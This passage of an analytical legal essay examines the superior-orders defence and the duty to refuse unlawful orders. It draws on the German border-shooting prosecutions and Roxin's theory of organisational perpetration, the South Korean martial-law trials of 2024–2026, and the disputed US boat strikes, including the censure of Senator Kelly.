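In November 1992 the Federal Court of Justice upheld the convictions for a different reason. It accepted that the Act, as the GDR interpreted it, permitted what the guards had done. But it held that no court may apply a rule that puts the ban on leaving a country above the right to life, because such a rule is an obvious and intolerable breach of justice and human rights. Without that rule, the shooting was homicide under the GDR's own criminal code. The judges sentenced the guards under West German law because it was more lenient.

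The reasoning comes from Gustav Radbruch, a legal philosopher who argued after the Nazi period that an unjust statute normally still binds, but must give way when its conflict with justice becomes intolerable. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court approved this use of his argument in 1996, but only for extreme cases. The court held that the ban on retroactive punishment protects people's trust in laws made by a democratic legislature, and that it therefore does not protect soldiers whose state encouraged them to commit what its own written law called a serious crime.

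### An average soldier in the GDR

The guards could still plead superior orders. Under Article 5 of the West German military criminal code, a subordinate who commits a crime on orders is guilty only if he realised the act was unlawful, or if this was obvious in the circumstances he knew. The GDR's code had much the same rule and exempted soldiers from punishment for refusing criminal orders, so the duty to refuse already existed in its written law.

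The judges asked whether an average soldier with the same information would have seen the breach without further thought or inquiry. This test goes back to BGH (1993), on the shooting of a young man called Chris Gueffroy. It resembles the American test of ordinary sense and understanding, but here the average soldier had grown up in the GDR and received its political training. The Federal Court of Justice nevertheless held that killing an unarmed fugitive with sustained fire was so dreadful that even an indoctrinated person must have seen at once that it was unlawful.

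The Constitutional Court warned that judges could not treat a breach as obvious to a soldier merely because it was grave. They had to explain why someone with his education and indoctrination was able to recognise it. The court conceded that the criminal courts had not examined this question in detail, but decided that they had explained enough. That was generous, because the passage it relied on mostly restates how dreadful the shooting was.

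### K.-H. W. v. Germany

K.-H. W., one of the men whose cases the Constitutional Court decided, was twenty at the time of the shooting. His father, a career officer, had pressed him to enlist for a three-year term. One night in February 1972, K.-H. W. and another guard saw Manfred Weylandt swimming away from East Berlin. They shouted and fired warning shots, and then a shot from one of them hit Weylandt in the head and he drowned. Each guard received a decoration and a bonus of 150 marks. Officials told Weylandt's widow that he had killed himself.

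In 1993, a Berlin court gave K.-H. W. a suspended sentence of one year and ten months. It pointed out that he could have fired into the water without fear of punishment, because nobody could have traced exactly where a bullet went below the surface.

K.-H. W. complained to the European Court of Human Rights, which decided against him in March 2001 by fourteen votes to three. The majority thought he could have foreseen in 1972 that the shooting was a crime, because the GDR's constitution and criminal code were public and both protected life. He had also volunteered, knowing that he might have to fire on unarmed people. The judges said that even a private soldier could not show "total, blind obedience" to orders that flagrantly breached the GDR's own legal principles and the right to life.

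Judge Cabral Barreto dissented because he believed that any normal person in K.-H. W.'s position would have done the same. In his view, K.-H. W. had no case law to guide him, a GDR lawyer would presumably have told him that firing was lawful, and he could foresee a disciplinary inquiry if he did not fire. Judge Pellonpää, joined by Judge Zupančič, found it somewhat unreasonable to expect a private to resolve a conflict between the police statute and orders from the bodies that the constitution put in charge of defence. Pellonpää also cited a 1988 German judgment acquitting a customs officer who had fired at a fleeing motorcyclist.

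Judge Bratza voted with the majority, but with some hesitation, and Judge Vajić joined his opinion. He accepted that K.-H. W. could hardly have foreseen a prosecution, but he distinguished this from whether K.-H. W. could have foreseen that shooting a defenceless swimmer was an offence.

Bratza's distinction is the best defence of the judgment. A government does not make a crime lawful by rewarding it, even though this makes punishment unlikely. But the dissenters have a point, because the GDR's officers taught their men that the law permitted these shots, and an order is manifestly unlawful only if a soldier can see that it is illegal as well as cruel. A suspended sentence was a sensible response to that doubt.

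### The leaders

On 26 July 1994, the day it upheld K.-H. W.'s conviction, the Federal Court of Justice also decided the case of three members of the National Defence Council. They were Kessler, defence minister from 1985, Fritz Streletz, the Council's secretary, and Hans Albrecht, who had run the party in one of the border districts. Honecker had died in Chile two months earlier, after a Berlin court ended his trial because he had terminal cancer.

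The trial court had convicted Kessler and Streletz of inciting homicide and Albrecht of aiding it. It thought none of them had controlled the killings, because each guard decided whether and how to shoot, and border officers could have switched off the mines if necessary.

The Federal Court of Justice instead convicted all three as perpetrators who had killed through other people. Every order at the border derived from the defence minister's annual orders, which he could not issue without a decision of the Council. The three men knew that the troops carried out the orders, and they had received reports of the deaths. In 1974 they had attended the meeting at which Honecker said that guards must use their firearms ruthlessly and that those who did deserved praise.

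The reclassification did not change the sentences of Kessler (seven and a half years) and Streletz (five and a half years), because German law sets the same sentencing range for inciting a crime as for committing it. Albrecht's sentence of three and a half years had to be increased because the minimum for homicide was five.

Kessler and Streletz also complained to the European Court of Human Rights, together with Egon Krenz, who had briefly succeeded Honecker in 1989. Krenz called his conviction "winner's justice" on the grounds that the orders to shoot had been legal in the GDR (RFE/RL). The court rejected the complaints on the same day as K.-H. W.'s, this time unanimously, with even the judges who dissented in his case agreeing (Oxman and Rudolf, 2001, *Streletz, Kessler and Krenz v. Germany and K.-H W. v. Germany*). It ruled against the leaders because they were responsible for the practice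 on which they now relied. They had kept up a border regime that they knew, or should have known, flagrantly breached the GDR's own laws. Pellonpää wrote that the leaders could not invoke that system with clean hands, whereas K.-H. W. was to some extent its victim. By the time of the judgment, Kessler and Streletz were already free, having served about two thirds of their sentences in semi-open custody (European Court of Human Rights, 2001, *Case of Streletz, Kessler and Krenz v. Germany*).

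### Roxin's theory

The idea that a leader can commit a crime through an organisation comes from Claus Roxin, a German professor of criminal law. He published it in 1963, two years after the Jerusalem trial of Adolf Eichmann, who had organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps. His argument has four steps:

1. The perpetrator of a crime is the person who controls whether and how it happens. Someone who merely persuades him to do it is an instigator.
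2. A person can control a crime that somebody else carries out, by coercing him or by exploiting his mistake. A doctor who hands an unsuspecting nurse a poisoned syringe is an example.
3. The head of an organised power structure needs neither coercion nor deception because the people who carry out his orders are replaceable. If one of them refuses, another does the job, so the order leads to the crime almost automatically.
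4. The leader therefore controls the crime, although the person who carries it out knows what he is doing and is fully guilty too. The same is true of everyone in between who passes the order on with command authority of his own.

Roxin meant his theory for organisations that operate outside the law, such as a criminal regime. The Federal Court of Justice put less weight on whether subordinates were replaceable and more on the regular procedures that an order sets off and subordinates' unconditional readiness to carry it out. It also thought the same reasoning could apply to the mafia and to businesses. Two years later, in BGH (1996), the court applied indirect perpetration where the order to shoot was only implied.

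The main objection is that the theory treats a responsible adult as somebody else's tool. Several German scholars hold that if the guard acts freely and is guilty of homicide, nobody else can have controlled what he did. They would convict the leader as an instigator or as a joint perpetrator. Roxin answered that joint perpetrators decide on a crime together and divide the work, but belonging to the same organisation is not a joint decision, and a man at headquarters often doesn't know who will carry out his order.

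The idea of replaceability also fits individual shootings at the border poorly. The GDR could replace any guard by the next shift, but it could not replace W. and H. while Schmidt was on the ladder. If both had aimed to miss, he would probably have got over. The Einsatzgruppen judges similarly answered that a commander's refusal would at least have stopped that day's execution. Roxin's theory is more convincing about the border as a whole, because Honecker could be confident that most guards would shoot, even though he could not be sure of any particular one.

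### Fujimori and Katanga

Courts outside Germany have also used the theory. In April 2009 Peru's Supreme Court sentenced Alberto Fujimori, president from 1990 to 2000, to 25 years in prison. An army intelligence squad known as the Colina group had murdered fifteen people at a party in the Barrios Altos district of Lima in 1991, and nine students and a lecturer from La Cantuta university in 1992. The prosecution had no written order from Fujimori for the killings, so the judges inferred his control from circumstantial evidence such as his direct authority over the intelligence services, and convicted him as an indirect perpetrator. Replaceability is doubtful here as well, since a small, specially trained death squad is harder to replace than a border guard.

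The ICC read the theory into Article 25 of the *Rome Statute*, which covers crimes committed through another person. In 2008 its judges used it to send Germain Katanga to trial over an attack on the Congolese village of Bogoro, where militia fighters had killed many civilians. The trial judges also accepted the theory, but in 2014 a majority found that it did not fit the facts. Katanga's militia was a loose group of local commanders and fighters, and the evidence did not show that they carried out his orders automatically. The majority convicted him only as an accessory, mainly because he had helped supply the attackers with weapons, and he received a twelve-year prison sentence.

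Judge Van den Wyngaert, who later voted to acquit Bemba, criticised the theory in 2012 in the case of Katanga's former co-accused. She argued that the Statute refers to a crime committed through another *person*, and that controlling an organisation is different from controlling the person who kills. Her objection is strongest in a case like Katanga's, where the leader may have had little influence over the men who did the killing. It is weaker for a disciplined army, where controlling the organisation is closer to controlling the people in it.

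### Who could refuse at a wire

A guard could decide not to kill until the moment he fired, and he could see whom he was about to shoot. He could also refuse secretly by missing. The trial judges in Kessler's case noted that the State Borders Act required a guard to consider whether shooting was proportionate, which a mine cannot do. The European Court of Human Rights likewise condemned the devices for their "automatic and indiscriminate effect". With an SM-70, every chance to refuse came before anybody touched the wire:

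| Moment | Who could have refused | What he could know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The decision to install | Members of the National Defence Council | That the device was usually lethal |
| The annual order | The defence minister and his staff | The same, and later the reports of deaths |
| Mounting and arming | The border troops who did the work | That it would fire at whoever touched the wire, but not who that would be |
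| While the device was live | Officers who could switch it off | That somebody might come at any time |
| When the wire moved | Nobody | |

After the explosion, people at the scene could only decide how quickly to help. GDR law made it an offence not to assist someone whose life was in danger, but the guards who found Vogler did not hurry to help him.

The soldiers who mounted the automatic guns are the hardest to judge. The Federal Court of Justice held that they too had acted unlawfully, so in principle they should have refused. But the court had called the guards' crime obvious because they had directed sustained fire at an unarmed person in front of them, whereas a soldier fixing a gun to an empty fence could tell himself that nobody would risk touching it. The court conceded that the trial judges had not examined these soldiers' intent, though it considered intent self-evident at least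 for the superiors who gave the orders. It did not need to settle the question for each soldier, because a leader can be an indirect perpetrator whether or not the soldier who carries out the order knows that it is wrong.

The prosecutions differed in the same way. The 1994 judgment refers to separate trials of the guards when it describes the two shootings, but it mentions no trial of the soldiers who installed the devices that caused the other five deaths. It held Kessler and his colleagues responsible for those five, each man only for deaths that occurred after he had joined the Council. Without indirect perpetration or incitement, these deaths might have had no identifiable perpetrator.

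Both those charges require another person, and the GDR's leaders still needed thousands of people to mount 60,000 devices. A leader who armed such a device himself would be a direct perpetrator, and a court could convict him without Roxin's theory.

The SM-70 resembles an autonomous weapon in that nobody decides to fire at the moment it fires, but the comparison fails for software that adapts. An SM-70 reacted to a pull on the wire in the same way every time. Kessler had seen the trial results, so he could not claim to be surprised when it killed somebody. If software has learned from data how to choose its targets, and may choose differently after an update or in new surroundings, the leader who orders its use may not know whom it will attack. That makes the mental element of a crime much harder to prove. Such software might, however, be able to recognise an unarmed person and not fire,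 which a trip wire could not do.

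## South Korea, December 2024: a president's order and the officers who received it

Late on 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law on television, and soldiers flew by helicopter to the National Assembly, where the opposition had a majority. Under the constitution, a majority of lawmakers can vote to end martial law, so Yoon had a few hours at most to stop them from voting, whereas the East German leaders had decades to build up their border regime. With so little time, an officer could defeat him just by delaying.

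The martial law was South Korea's first in 44 years, and nobody died during it. According to News Ghana's *South Korea Jails Former President for Life Over Martial Law*, 190 of the 300 lawmakers voted unanimously within three hours to lift it, and Yoon formally withdrew it about six hours after announcing it.

### Who received which order

Yoon planned the operation with his defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun. The Supreme Court, in a passage quoted by OhmyNews (2026), found that the deployment of troops and the martial law proclamation followed a plan the two men had made beforehand. Five senior commanders then had parts to play. Choi (최, 2026), in *'계엄軍 지휘부' 모두 실형*, gives the fullest account of what the Seoul Central District Court found when it convicted them on 21 September 2026:

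| Commander | What the court found |
| --- | --- |
| Yeo In-hyung, Defence Counterintelligence Command | He met Yoon and Kim several times in advance. His notes covered the arrest of fourteen prominent people, places to detain them, and the election commission's servers. |
| Lee Jin-woo, Capital Defence Command | The day before, he wrote a plan to seal off the Assembly with an anti-terrorist unit. He sent troops there and passed on an order to drag lawmakers out. |
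| Kwak Jong-keun, Army Special Warfare Command | He sent special forces into the Assembly and took the leading part in trying to block the vote. |
| Moon Sang-ho, Defence Intelligence Command | He helped plan the detention of election officials and sent troops to the election commission. |
| Park An-su, army chief of staff and martial law commander | He issued a proclamation banning all political activity and asked the police chief to close the Assembly. |

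After reading the proclamation, the police stopped everyone from entering the Assembly, including lawmakers.

Yoon also bypassed his minister that night and gave orders directly to commanders. The court found that he told Lee Jin-woo to have troops enter the chamber and carry the lawmakers out one by one. According to CNA's *South Korea ex-commanders jailed up to 18 years over martial law*, the indictment alleged that he also told Lee the troops could shoot if they had to, and that he urged Kwak to get inside quickly because too few lawmakers had arrived for a valid vote.

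### Where the orders slowed down

The first delay was to the special forces' helicopters, which arrived about forty minutes late. The Capital Defence Command controls the airspace over central Seoul, and its colonel in charge of operations later told a parliamentary committee that he had held back clearance because nobody would tell him what the helicopters were for.

Lee Jin-woo's order then reached Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, who commanded troops at the Assembly. In February 2025 Cho testified to the Constitutional Court that Lee had told him to go in and bring the lawmakers out. Cho asked Lee to reconsider and to consult the special warfare commander. He also told the reinforcements not to cross the bridge to the Assembly. Lieutenant Colonel Kim Hyung-ki, a special forces battalion commander, testified at Yoon's criminal trial that his brigade commander had ordered him to break down the doors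 and drag lawmakers out. Kim did not pass the order on to his men, and he told the judges to punish him for disobedience if they had to punish somebody.

A senior counterintelligence officer told lawmakers that Yeo had ordered him to copy or remove the election commission's servers. He said the command's legal officers had objected, and he had then told his teams to stay away from the building. Yeo denied under oath that he had given such an order, and the district court convicted him of perjury for that denial.

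These witnesses spoke after the attempt had failed, when they had good reason to stress their own reluctance. But the district judges, who convicted Lee, also found that the troops had used no direct force at the Assembly because field commanders and soldiers carried out their mission passively and citizens resisted. The Constitutional Court had reached much the same view in April 2025. Both courts partly credited the crowd, so the officers' restraint may not have been enough on its own.

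Other officers complied. Kim Hyun-tae, who commanded the special forces' 707th Special Missions Group, led troops who broke the Assembly's windows and cut off its power, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-special forces commander sentenced to 12-year prison term for martial law role* (2026).

The orders grew more obviously unlawful as the night went on. A soldier boarding a helicopter could believe that North Korea had attacked, and securing a public building is ordinary work for an army. An order to remove elected lawmakers before they could vote is much harder to mistake for a lawful one. Cho and Kim Hyung-ki both took their troops to the Assembly as ordered, but balked when told to remove the lawmakers.

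### What Yoon disputes

Yoon says he declared martial law to warn an opposition that was abusing its power to legislate. In his final statement to the appeal court in November 2026, quoted by OhmyNews, he said that he had sent a small number of barely armed troops to keep order, that they had hurt nobody, and that he had lifted martial law when the Assembly asked him to. He argued that a president who accepts parliament's control in this way cannot be guilty of insurrection.

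Relying on other people's conduct weakens this argument. If officers on the spot held back an order to carry lawmakers out of the chamber, the absence of casualties is not evidence that Yoon never gave it. He also accepted the vote only after troops had failed to prevent it.

Kwak testified that Yoon told him to break down the door and pull out the people inside. Kim Yong-hyun told the Constitutional Court that the instruction concerned *yowon* (agents), not *uiwon* (lawmakers), and was meant to withdraw soldiers from a dangerous crush. The court rejected Kim's account. I-CONnect's *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon* describes the court's unanimous decision to remove Yoon from office, which concerned his breaches of the constitution and was not a criminal verdict.

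### The trials

South Korean law defines insurrection as a riot with the purpose of subverting the constitution, which includes using force to stop a constitutional body such as parliament from functioning. The court must decide whether each defendant led it, played a key role or had a lesser part. Many of the cases were still open in early December 2026:

| Defendant | Charge | Latest sentence | Status |
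| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yoon | Leading an insurrection | Life, February 2026 | Appeal ruling due on 26 January 2027 |
| Yoon | Obstructing his arrest, bypassing the Cabinet, and related charges | 7 years | Final since July 2026 |
| Yoon | Aiding the enemy by sending drones over Pyongyang | 23 years, December 2026 | Reduced on appeal from 30 |
| Kim Yong-hyun | Key role in the insurrection | 30 years, February 2026 | Appeal heard with Yoon's |
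| Yeo, Lee, Moon, Park and Kwak | Key roles in the insurrection | 18, 15, 12, 10 and 9 years, September 2026 | First judgment |
| Kim Hyun-tae and two brigadier generals | Key roles in the insurrection | 12, 10 and 5 years, August 2026 | First judgment |

The special counsel, a prosecutor appointed for these cases, has asked the appeal court to sentence Yoon to death and Kim Yong-hyun to life in prison, according to The Korea Times' *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case* (2026). South Korea has not executed anyone since 1997.

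The drone case concerns flights in late 2024 that prosecutors say Yoon ordered to provoke North Korea and create a pretext for martial law. The Los Angeles Times' *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026) reports that his lawyers call the flights a response to the rubbish-filled balloons North Korea had been sending south. The appeal judges also sentenced Kim Yong-hyun to 23 years and Yeo to ten in this case, and gave the former head of the drone command a suspended sentence, according to Segye Ilbo's (세계일보) *'평양 무인기 투입' 尹, 2심 징역 23년*.

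In October 2026 a Seoul court acquitted two former generals accused of meeting at a fast-food restaurant to help plan martial law hours before the declaration, according to The Korea Herald's *Court acquits ex-generals accused of planning martial law at burger joint* (2026).

### Obedience as a defence

Four of the five commanders, all but Kwak, argued that they had not meant to join an insurrection. The judges responded by examining what each man had known. Yeo had discussed the purpose of martial law with Yoon and the minister beforehand, and Lee had written down his plan for the Assembly. Moon's command has no power to investigate anyone in peacetime, so he must have realised that it could not lawfully arrest and question election officials. Such knowledge would also defeat the defence in Article 33 of the *Rome Statute*.

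None of the five had refused, so the court never had to decide how much credit a refusal deserves. It did count some restraint in their favour, including Lee's instruction that his men go unarmed and Park's ban on the special forces using tasers and blank rounds. The judges also gave Lee credit for the absence of direct force at the Assembly, which is odd because they attributed that absence to his subordinates and the citizens outside.

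Kwak received the shortest sentence of the five, although the court thought he had done the most to block the vote. He had submitted a written confession early and testified consistently against Yoon, and the special counsel law requires a lighter sentence for such help. At his last hearing he said he deeply regretted sending his subordinates. Such a reduction rewards an officer for telling the truth after an illegal order has failed, but gives him little reason to refuse the order while it might still succeed.

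Officers below the top commanders still plead obedience. By 2 December 2026 the Defence Ministry had disciplined fifty people, 36 of them generals, and everyone except Kwak was contesting the decision, according to HeadTopics' summary of a Hankyoreh report (2026). They say they did not know what was going on and simply carried out their orders. One of the most outspoken is Yoo Seon-min, a former special forces battalion commander whose troops went to a polling company that night. He accuses the authorities of purging soldiers for doing their duty. His complaint deserves more sympathy than Yeo's, because an officer who learns his destination at the last minute has little time to work out why he is going. But the excuse weakens once he arrives at a private polling company and can see no enemy there.

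### The prime minister who objected

The clearest case of a court counting opposition in someone's favour is that of a civilian, Prime Minister Han Duck-soo. When Han learned of Yoon's plan, he warned Yoon that it would damage the economy and the country's reputation, and urged other ministers to dissuade him. He also suggested calling a Cabinet meeting, which the law requires before martial law, and helped gather enough ministers for a quorum. But after the declaration, he pressed ministers to sign the documents, and discussed with the interior minister how to carry out orders to seal off key institutions and cut power and water to media companies.

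An appeal court had sentenced Han to fifteen years in prison. On 19 November 2026 the Supreme Court upheld the findings about his conduct after the declaration, but by nine votes to three it quashed the conviction for his part in the Cabinet meeting and sent the case back for a new sentence. Choi (2026) explains in *대법, 12·3 계엄 첫 '내란행위' 판단* that the prosecution must prove, for each act, that the accused had the purpose of subverting the constitution at that moment. At a minimum, he must have foreseen that result as possible, worked towards it and been willing to accept it.

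According to Choi's longer report on the Han ruling, the majority urged caution for a practical reason. If judges inferred guilt too readily because a minister knew the plan was illegal and suggested a Cabinet meeting, future ministers would learn that it is safest not to suggest one. The three dissenters replied that in a coup by a sitting president, illegal acts look like normal government business. A minister who organises the proper meeting may therefore be making the coup look lawful, and Han already had the proclamation in his hands.

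Both arguments have merit, and they also apply to soldiers. An officer who stays in the chain of command can slow an order, as Cho did, but his presence also helps make the operation look legitimate. The majority's approach of judging each act separately seems better because it protects an official who tries to stop the plan without excusing any help he later gives it.

The Supreme Court also stated, for the first time, that the declaration of martial law was part of an insurrection. It warned that this did not determine whether defendants in other cases were guilty.

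### Korean law on refusing orders

In December 2024, Article 25 of the Framework Act on Military Status and Service required soldiers to obey their superiors' official orders, and did not mention unlawful ones. The military criminal code punished disobedience only if the order was legitimate. But the maximum penalty for disobeying a legitimate order was three years in prison, or seven in an area under martial law, so Yoon's declaration raised the sentence soldiers risked if they refused an order they wrongly thought was unlawful.

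The courts had filled part of the gap. In a 1988 ruling on police officers who had tortured a student to death, the Supreme Court held that a manifestly unlawful order is not an official order and that a subordinate has no duty to follow it. A Korean soldier could therefore refuse such an order, but he would know this only if he knew the case law, and there was no procedure for refusing.

The same principle can help convict the person who gave the order. Among other charges, Yoon was accused of abusing his power by having an aide draft false guidance for the foreign press. In Korean law this offence requires making somebody do what he has no duty to do. The trial judges acquitted Yoon of this one because they thought presidential aides had to carry out such instructions. The Seoul High Court convicted him of it in April 2026, ruling that officials need not follow unlawful instructions, as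 The Korea Herald's *Yoon Suk Yeol's sentence rises to 7 years in prison on appeal* reports.

By December 2025, lawmakers had introduced fourteen bills to amend the duty of obedience, according to the news agency Newspim (2026). In April 2026 the National Human Rights Commission urged the Assembly to pass a version with procedures for objecting to unlawful orders and refusing them. The Korea Herald's *Defense Ministry considers ways to enable troops to challenge unlawful orders* describes several changes to the Defence Ministry's own proposal. In November 2025 the ministry proposed letting soldiers refuse clearly illegal orders without suffering for it. Its February 2026 draft included a right to object when an order's legality was disputed. By June it favoured combining the two, so that a soldier would first object, allowing the order to be assessed, and could refuse in specific cases. Opposition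 lawmakers feared that soldiers would abuse such a right and disrupt the chain of command.

None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. The Assembly did pass an amendment requiring soldiers to be taught about the constitution and related laws so that they can recognise an unlawful order (Asia Today, 2026). A separate constitutional amendment failed in May 2026 after an opposition boycott and filibuster. Under it, martial law would have lapsed unless parliament approved it within 48 hours, according to The Standard's *South Korea parliament drops constitutional amendment vote tied to martial law*.

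The ministry intends to let a presidential decree determine who hears a soldier's objection, and the usefulness of its plan depends on that choice. If the objection goes to the officer who gave the order, the soldier gains little. An independent legal officer would be better. Even a slow procedure could help when a president is trying to act before a vote, as long as troops may wait for an answer before acting.

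### Refusal in series and in parallel

People who usually obey can still stop most orders if every one of them is needed to carry the order out. Suppose an order must pass through five people in turn, and each independently refuses with probability 0.2. The probability that all five obey is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33.

If the leader sends the order to three units in parallel and needs only one to obey, as at Kafr Qasim, where one platoon was enough for a massacre, the order fails only if all three refuse. When each unit refuses with probability 0.2, the order succeeds with probability 1 − 0.2³, or about 0.99. For an even chance of failure, each unit would have to refuse with probability 0.79, compared with 0.13 for each person in the chain of five. If there is no intermediary, nobody can refuse and the order is always carried out.

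Yoon sent his order to remove lawmakers down two chains of command, one under Kwak and the other under Lee, and both failed to carry it out. If each chain had three people who could stop the order, and each person refused independently with probability 0.2, a given chain would succeed with probability 0.8³, or about 0.51. The probability that at least one of the two would succeed is about 0.76.

One night cannot show that 0.2 is the wrong number, and all these figures are illustrative. The assumption of independence is more clearly wrong. Officers in both chains faced the same crowd and the same lawmakers, and each could learn that others were holding back. In the extreme case, where everyone makes the same choice and the probability of refusal is still 0.2, an order succeeds with probability 0.8 in either arrangement. The leader does much better than before with the chain of five and worse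 with the three units. (Copies of one AI model might come close to this extreme.)

A leader can also replace people who refuse. If he can replace each person in the chain of five once, and the substitute also refuses with probability 0.2, each step succeeds with probability 0.96 and the whole order with probability 0.82. But finding a willing substitute takes time, and on 3 December the lawmakers needed less than three hours to vote.

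## The United States, 2025–2026: boat strikes and the dispute over refusing orders

The South Korean officers had to judge one order within a few hours, whereas American forces have had to judge similar orders dozens of times over more than a year. In September 2025 President Donald Trump's administration began destroying boats in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific that it accused of smuggling drugs, along with the people on board. By late October 2026 the military had killed at least 240 people in more than 70 strikes, according to CBS News' *U.S. military destroys alleged drug boat in Pacific Ocean, killing 5 people*. AFP's *US says five dead in strike on alleged drug-smuggling boat* gives a slightly lower count of at least 235.

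Southern Command, which runs American operations in the region, usually says intelligence has confirmed that a boat was involved in drug trafficking, but offers no evidence. It posted a video of the strike on 27 October 2026, in which the boat does not appear to be moving before it explodes.

### The second strike of 2 September

The first strike of the campaign, on 2 September 2025, left two people alive. A source familiar with the matter told CBS News that they were trying to climb back onto the boat when the military hit it again. Some lawmakers asked whether the second strike was a war crime, and members of Congress demanded the unedited video. The Defense Department and several Republicans in Congress answered that the survivors may still have been taking part in the fight.

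The Department needs that answer because its own law of war manual cites an order to fire on the shipwrecked as an example of a clearly illegal order. The law of war protects shipwrecked people as long as they refrain from hostile acts, so the dispute is about what the two survivors were doing and what their attackers could see. Anybody would climb onto a wreck to avoid drowning, so doing so is poor evidence of hostility on its own. The Department would need something more, such as a weapon within reach.

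Criminal liability for the second strike depends on who ordered it. If a superior ordered beforehand that nobody should survive, he is liable for ordering the killings. If an officer decided on the second strike alone, his superiors can be liable only under command responsibility. Whoever fired had a duty to refuse if he could see that the targets were helpless survivors.

In May 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general announced an evaluation of whether the military had followed its targeting framework, from the commander's intent to the execution of a strike. CBS News reports that the evaluation will not examine whether the strikes were legal. The inspector general could therefore find that the military followed the framework even if the strikes were unlawful.

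Officials also told CBS News that the military had used an aircraft painted like a civilian plane in a September 2025 attack that killed eleven people. The law of war forbids killing an enemy by posing as a civilian, but lawyers could disagree about whether paint alone breaks that rule. A crew member would have found the legality of using the plane much harder to judge than that of an order to fire on people in the water.

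### Is it a war?

Trump says the United States is in an armed conflict with Latin American cartels and that the strikes are a necessary escalation to stop drugs that kill Americans. His administration calls the dead "narcoterrorists". *US military says it struck vessel in Eastern Pacific, killing five* (2026) reports that Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and independent United Nations experts call the strikes unlawful extrajudicial killings. Critics argue that the victims were apparently civilians who posed no immediate threat to the United States. They also note that the fentanyl behind many fatal overdoses usually arrives by land from Mexico.

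The answer matters more for the first strike on a boat than for a second strike on survivors:

| | In an armed conflict | Outside one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strike on a boat | Lawful against enemy fighters, but not against civilians who take no part in the fighting | Unlawful unless the people on board pose an immediate danger to life |
| Strike on shipwrecked survivors | Unlawful unless they are still fighting | Unlawful unless they pose an immediate danger to life |

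The administration has the weaker case even on the first strikes. An armed conflict with a private group requires sustained fighting against an organised force, and selling drugs is not fighting, however many people the drugs kill. If such a conflict did exist, carrying cargo for a cartel would still not by itself make a boatman a fighter.

If the critics are right that there is no armed conflict, the second strike would be murder under ordinary American law and not a war crime.

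A crew member did not necessarily have a duty to refuse every strike. He is told that the country is at war and that intelligence has identified the boat, and he cannot check either claim. Under the ordinary-understanding test from Calley's case, he could well have a defence for the first strikes. That defence gets weaker as the strikes continue, because by late 2026 anyone who followed the news had heard the arguments against the strikes.

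### How a soldier can test an order

American military courts presume that an order is lawful. The National Institute of Military Justice (2026), a non-profit organisation of military lawyers and scholars, quotes a description of this as "a strong presumption of legality". Senator Mark Kelly's lawyers, quoted in Rizzo's *Judge halts Hegseth's bid to punish Sen. Kelly for video message*, describe the exception as "a patently illegal order, such as one that directs the commission of a crime".

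A soldier who doubts that an order is lawful can ask his commander or a military lawyer, but both work for the organisation that gave the order. He can't normally get a court to rule on the order in advance. If he refuses, his own court-martial is usually the first chance to have a judge decide whether it was lawful.

The judge may also refuse to consider a soldier's best argument, that the operation itself is illegal. Nohle, in *Reforming Military Obedience*, sorts the legal limits on a government's use of force by the values they protect: peace, democracy and human dignity. The ban on wars of aggression protects peace, and the constitutional rules on who may authorise a war protect democracy. Nohle argues that a soldier may in practice rely only on the rules that protect dignity, such as those against torture or killing prisoners. A soldier must therefore refuse to shoot a captive but can't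 refuse to deploy on the ground that Congress never approved the war. Her examples include Michael New, an army medic whom a court-martial convicted after he refused to wear United Nations insignia for a mission to Macedonia in the 1990s. He argued that the deployment was illegal, and lost in both the military and the civilian courts.

Legal advice from the government makes refusal harder still. The Detainee Treatment Act of 2005 gives American interrogators of suspected foreign terrorists a defence if a person of ordinary sense and understanding would not have known that their practices were unlawful. Under the Act, good-faith reliance on a lawyer's advice is an important factor in deciding this. The Act does not apply to boat strikes, but a court would probably reason in a similar way about a pilot who had heard that government lawyers had approved his mission. This is fair to the pilot,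 but it also means that a government can make an order less manifestly unlawful by getting a lawyer to approve it, unless the order is so plainly criminal that no advice could excuse obeying it.

Courts can take a long time to decide whether an order is lawful. In June 2025 Trump took control of 4,000 members of the California National Guard, the state's part-time military force, and sent troops to Los Angeles during protests against deportations. A federal judge quickly blocked the deployment, but three appeal judges allowed it to go ahead. The Los Angeles Times' *9th Circuit blocks path for Trump to again deploy national guard* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the same three judges ruled by two votes to one that Trump had exceeded his powers. The troops had received orders to leave Los Angeles in December 2025. A guardsman who refused to deploy in the summer of 2025 would have been right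 about the law, but for sixteen months that court's most recent ruling would have been against him.

The dispute over sending troops to Portland, Oregon, shows the danger of presuming that superiors have better information. Another panel of appeal judges let that deployment proceed, relying partly on data that the Justice Department later admitted was false.

### The video and the censure

On 18 November 2025, six Democratic members of Congress, all veterans of the armed forces or intelligence services, released a video addressed to serving troops. "Our laws are clear. You can refuse illegal orders," said Senator Mark Kelly, a retired navy captain who sits on the Senate Armed Services Committee. The video mentioned no specific order. Senator Elissa Slotkin, who also appeared in it, said that serving troops had told her they were worried about their own liability for operations such as the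 boat strikes. Trump called the video "seditious behavior, punishable by death".

Kelly's sentence is accurate, but the video did not mention the risk of acting on it. A soldier who refuses an order that is not clearly illegal can be punished if a court finds that the order was lawful.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth censured Kelly on 5 January 2026. In his letter, quoted in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026), he accused Kelly of a pattern of statements that "characterized lawful military operations as illegal" and advised troops to refuse orders related to those operations. Hegseth told the navy to consider reducing Kelly's retired rank, and therefore his pension, and warned that Kelly could be prosecuted if he continued. He also objected to Kelly's criticism of the dismissal of admirals and generals, according to The First Amendment Encyclopedia's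 *Mark Kelly v. Pete Hegseth* (2026).

Kelly sued a week later. Federal prosecutors meanwhile tried to indict all six lawmakers, but on 10 February a grand jury in Washington refused. On 12 February Judge Richard Leon, a George W. Bush appointee, issued a preliminary injunction that stops Hegseth from enforcing the censure or reducing Kelly's rank while the lawsuit continues. Leon held that Kelly was likely to win because no court had ever applied the limits on serving soldiers' speech to retired soldiers, let alone to one who helps oversee the military as a member of Congress. He rejected the argument that Kelly should first have appealed within the military, since Hegseth would have made the final decision on that appeal.

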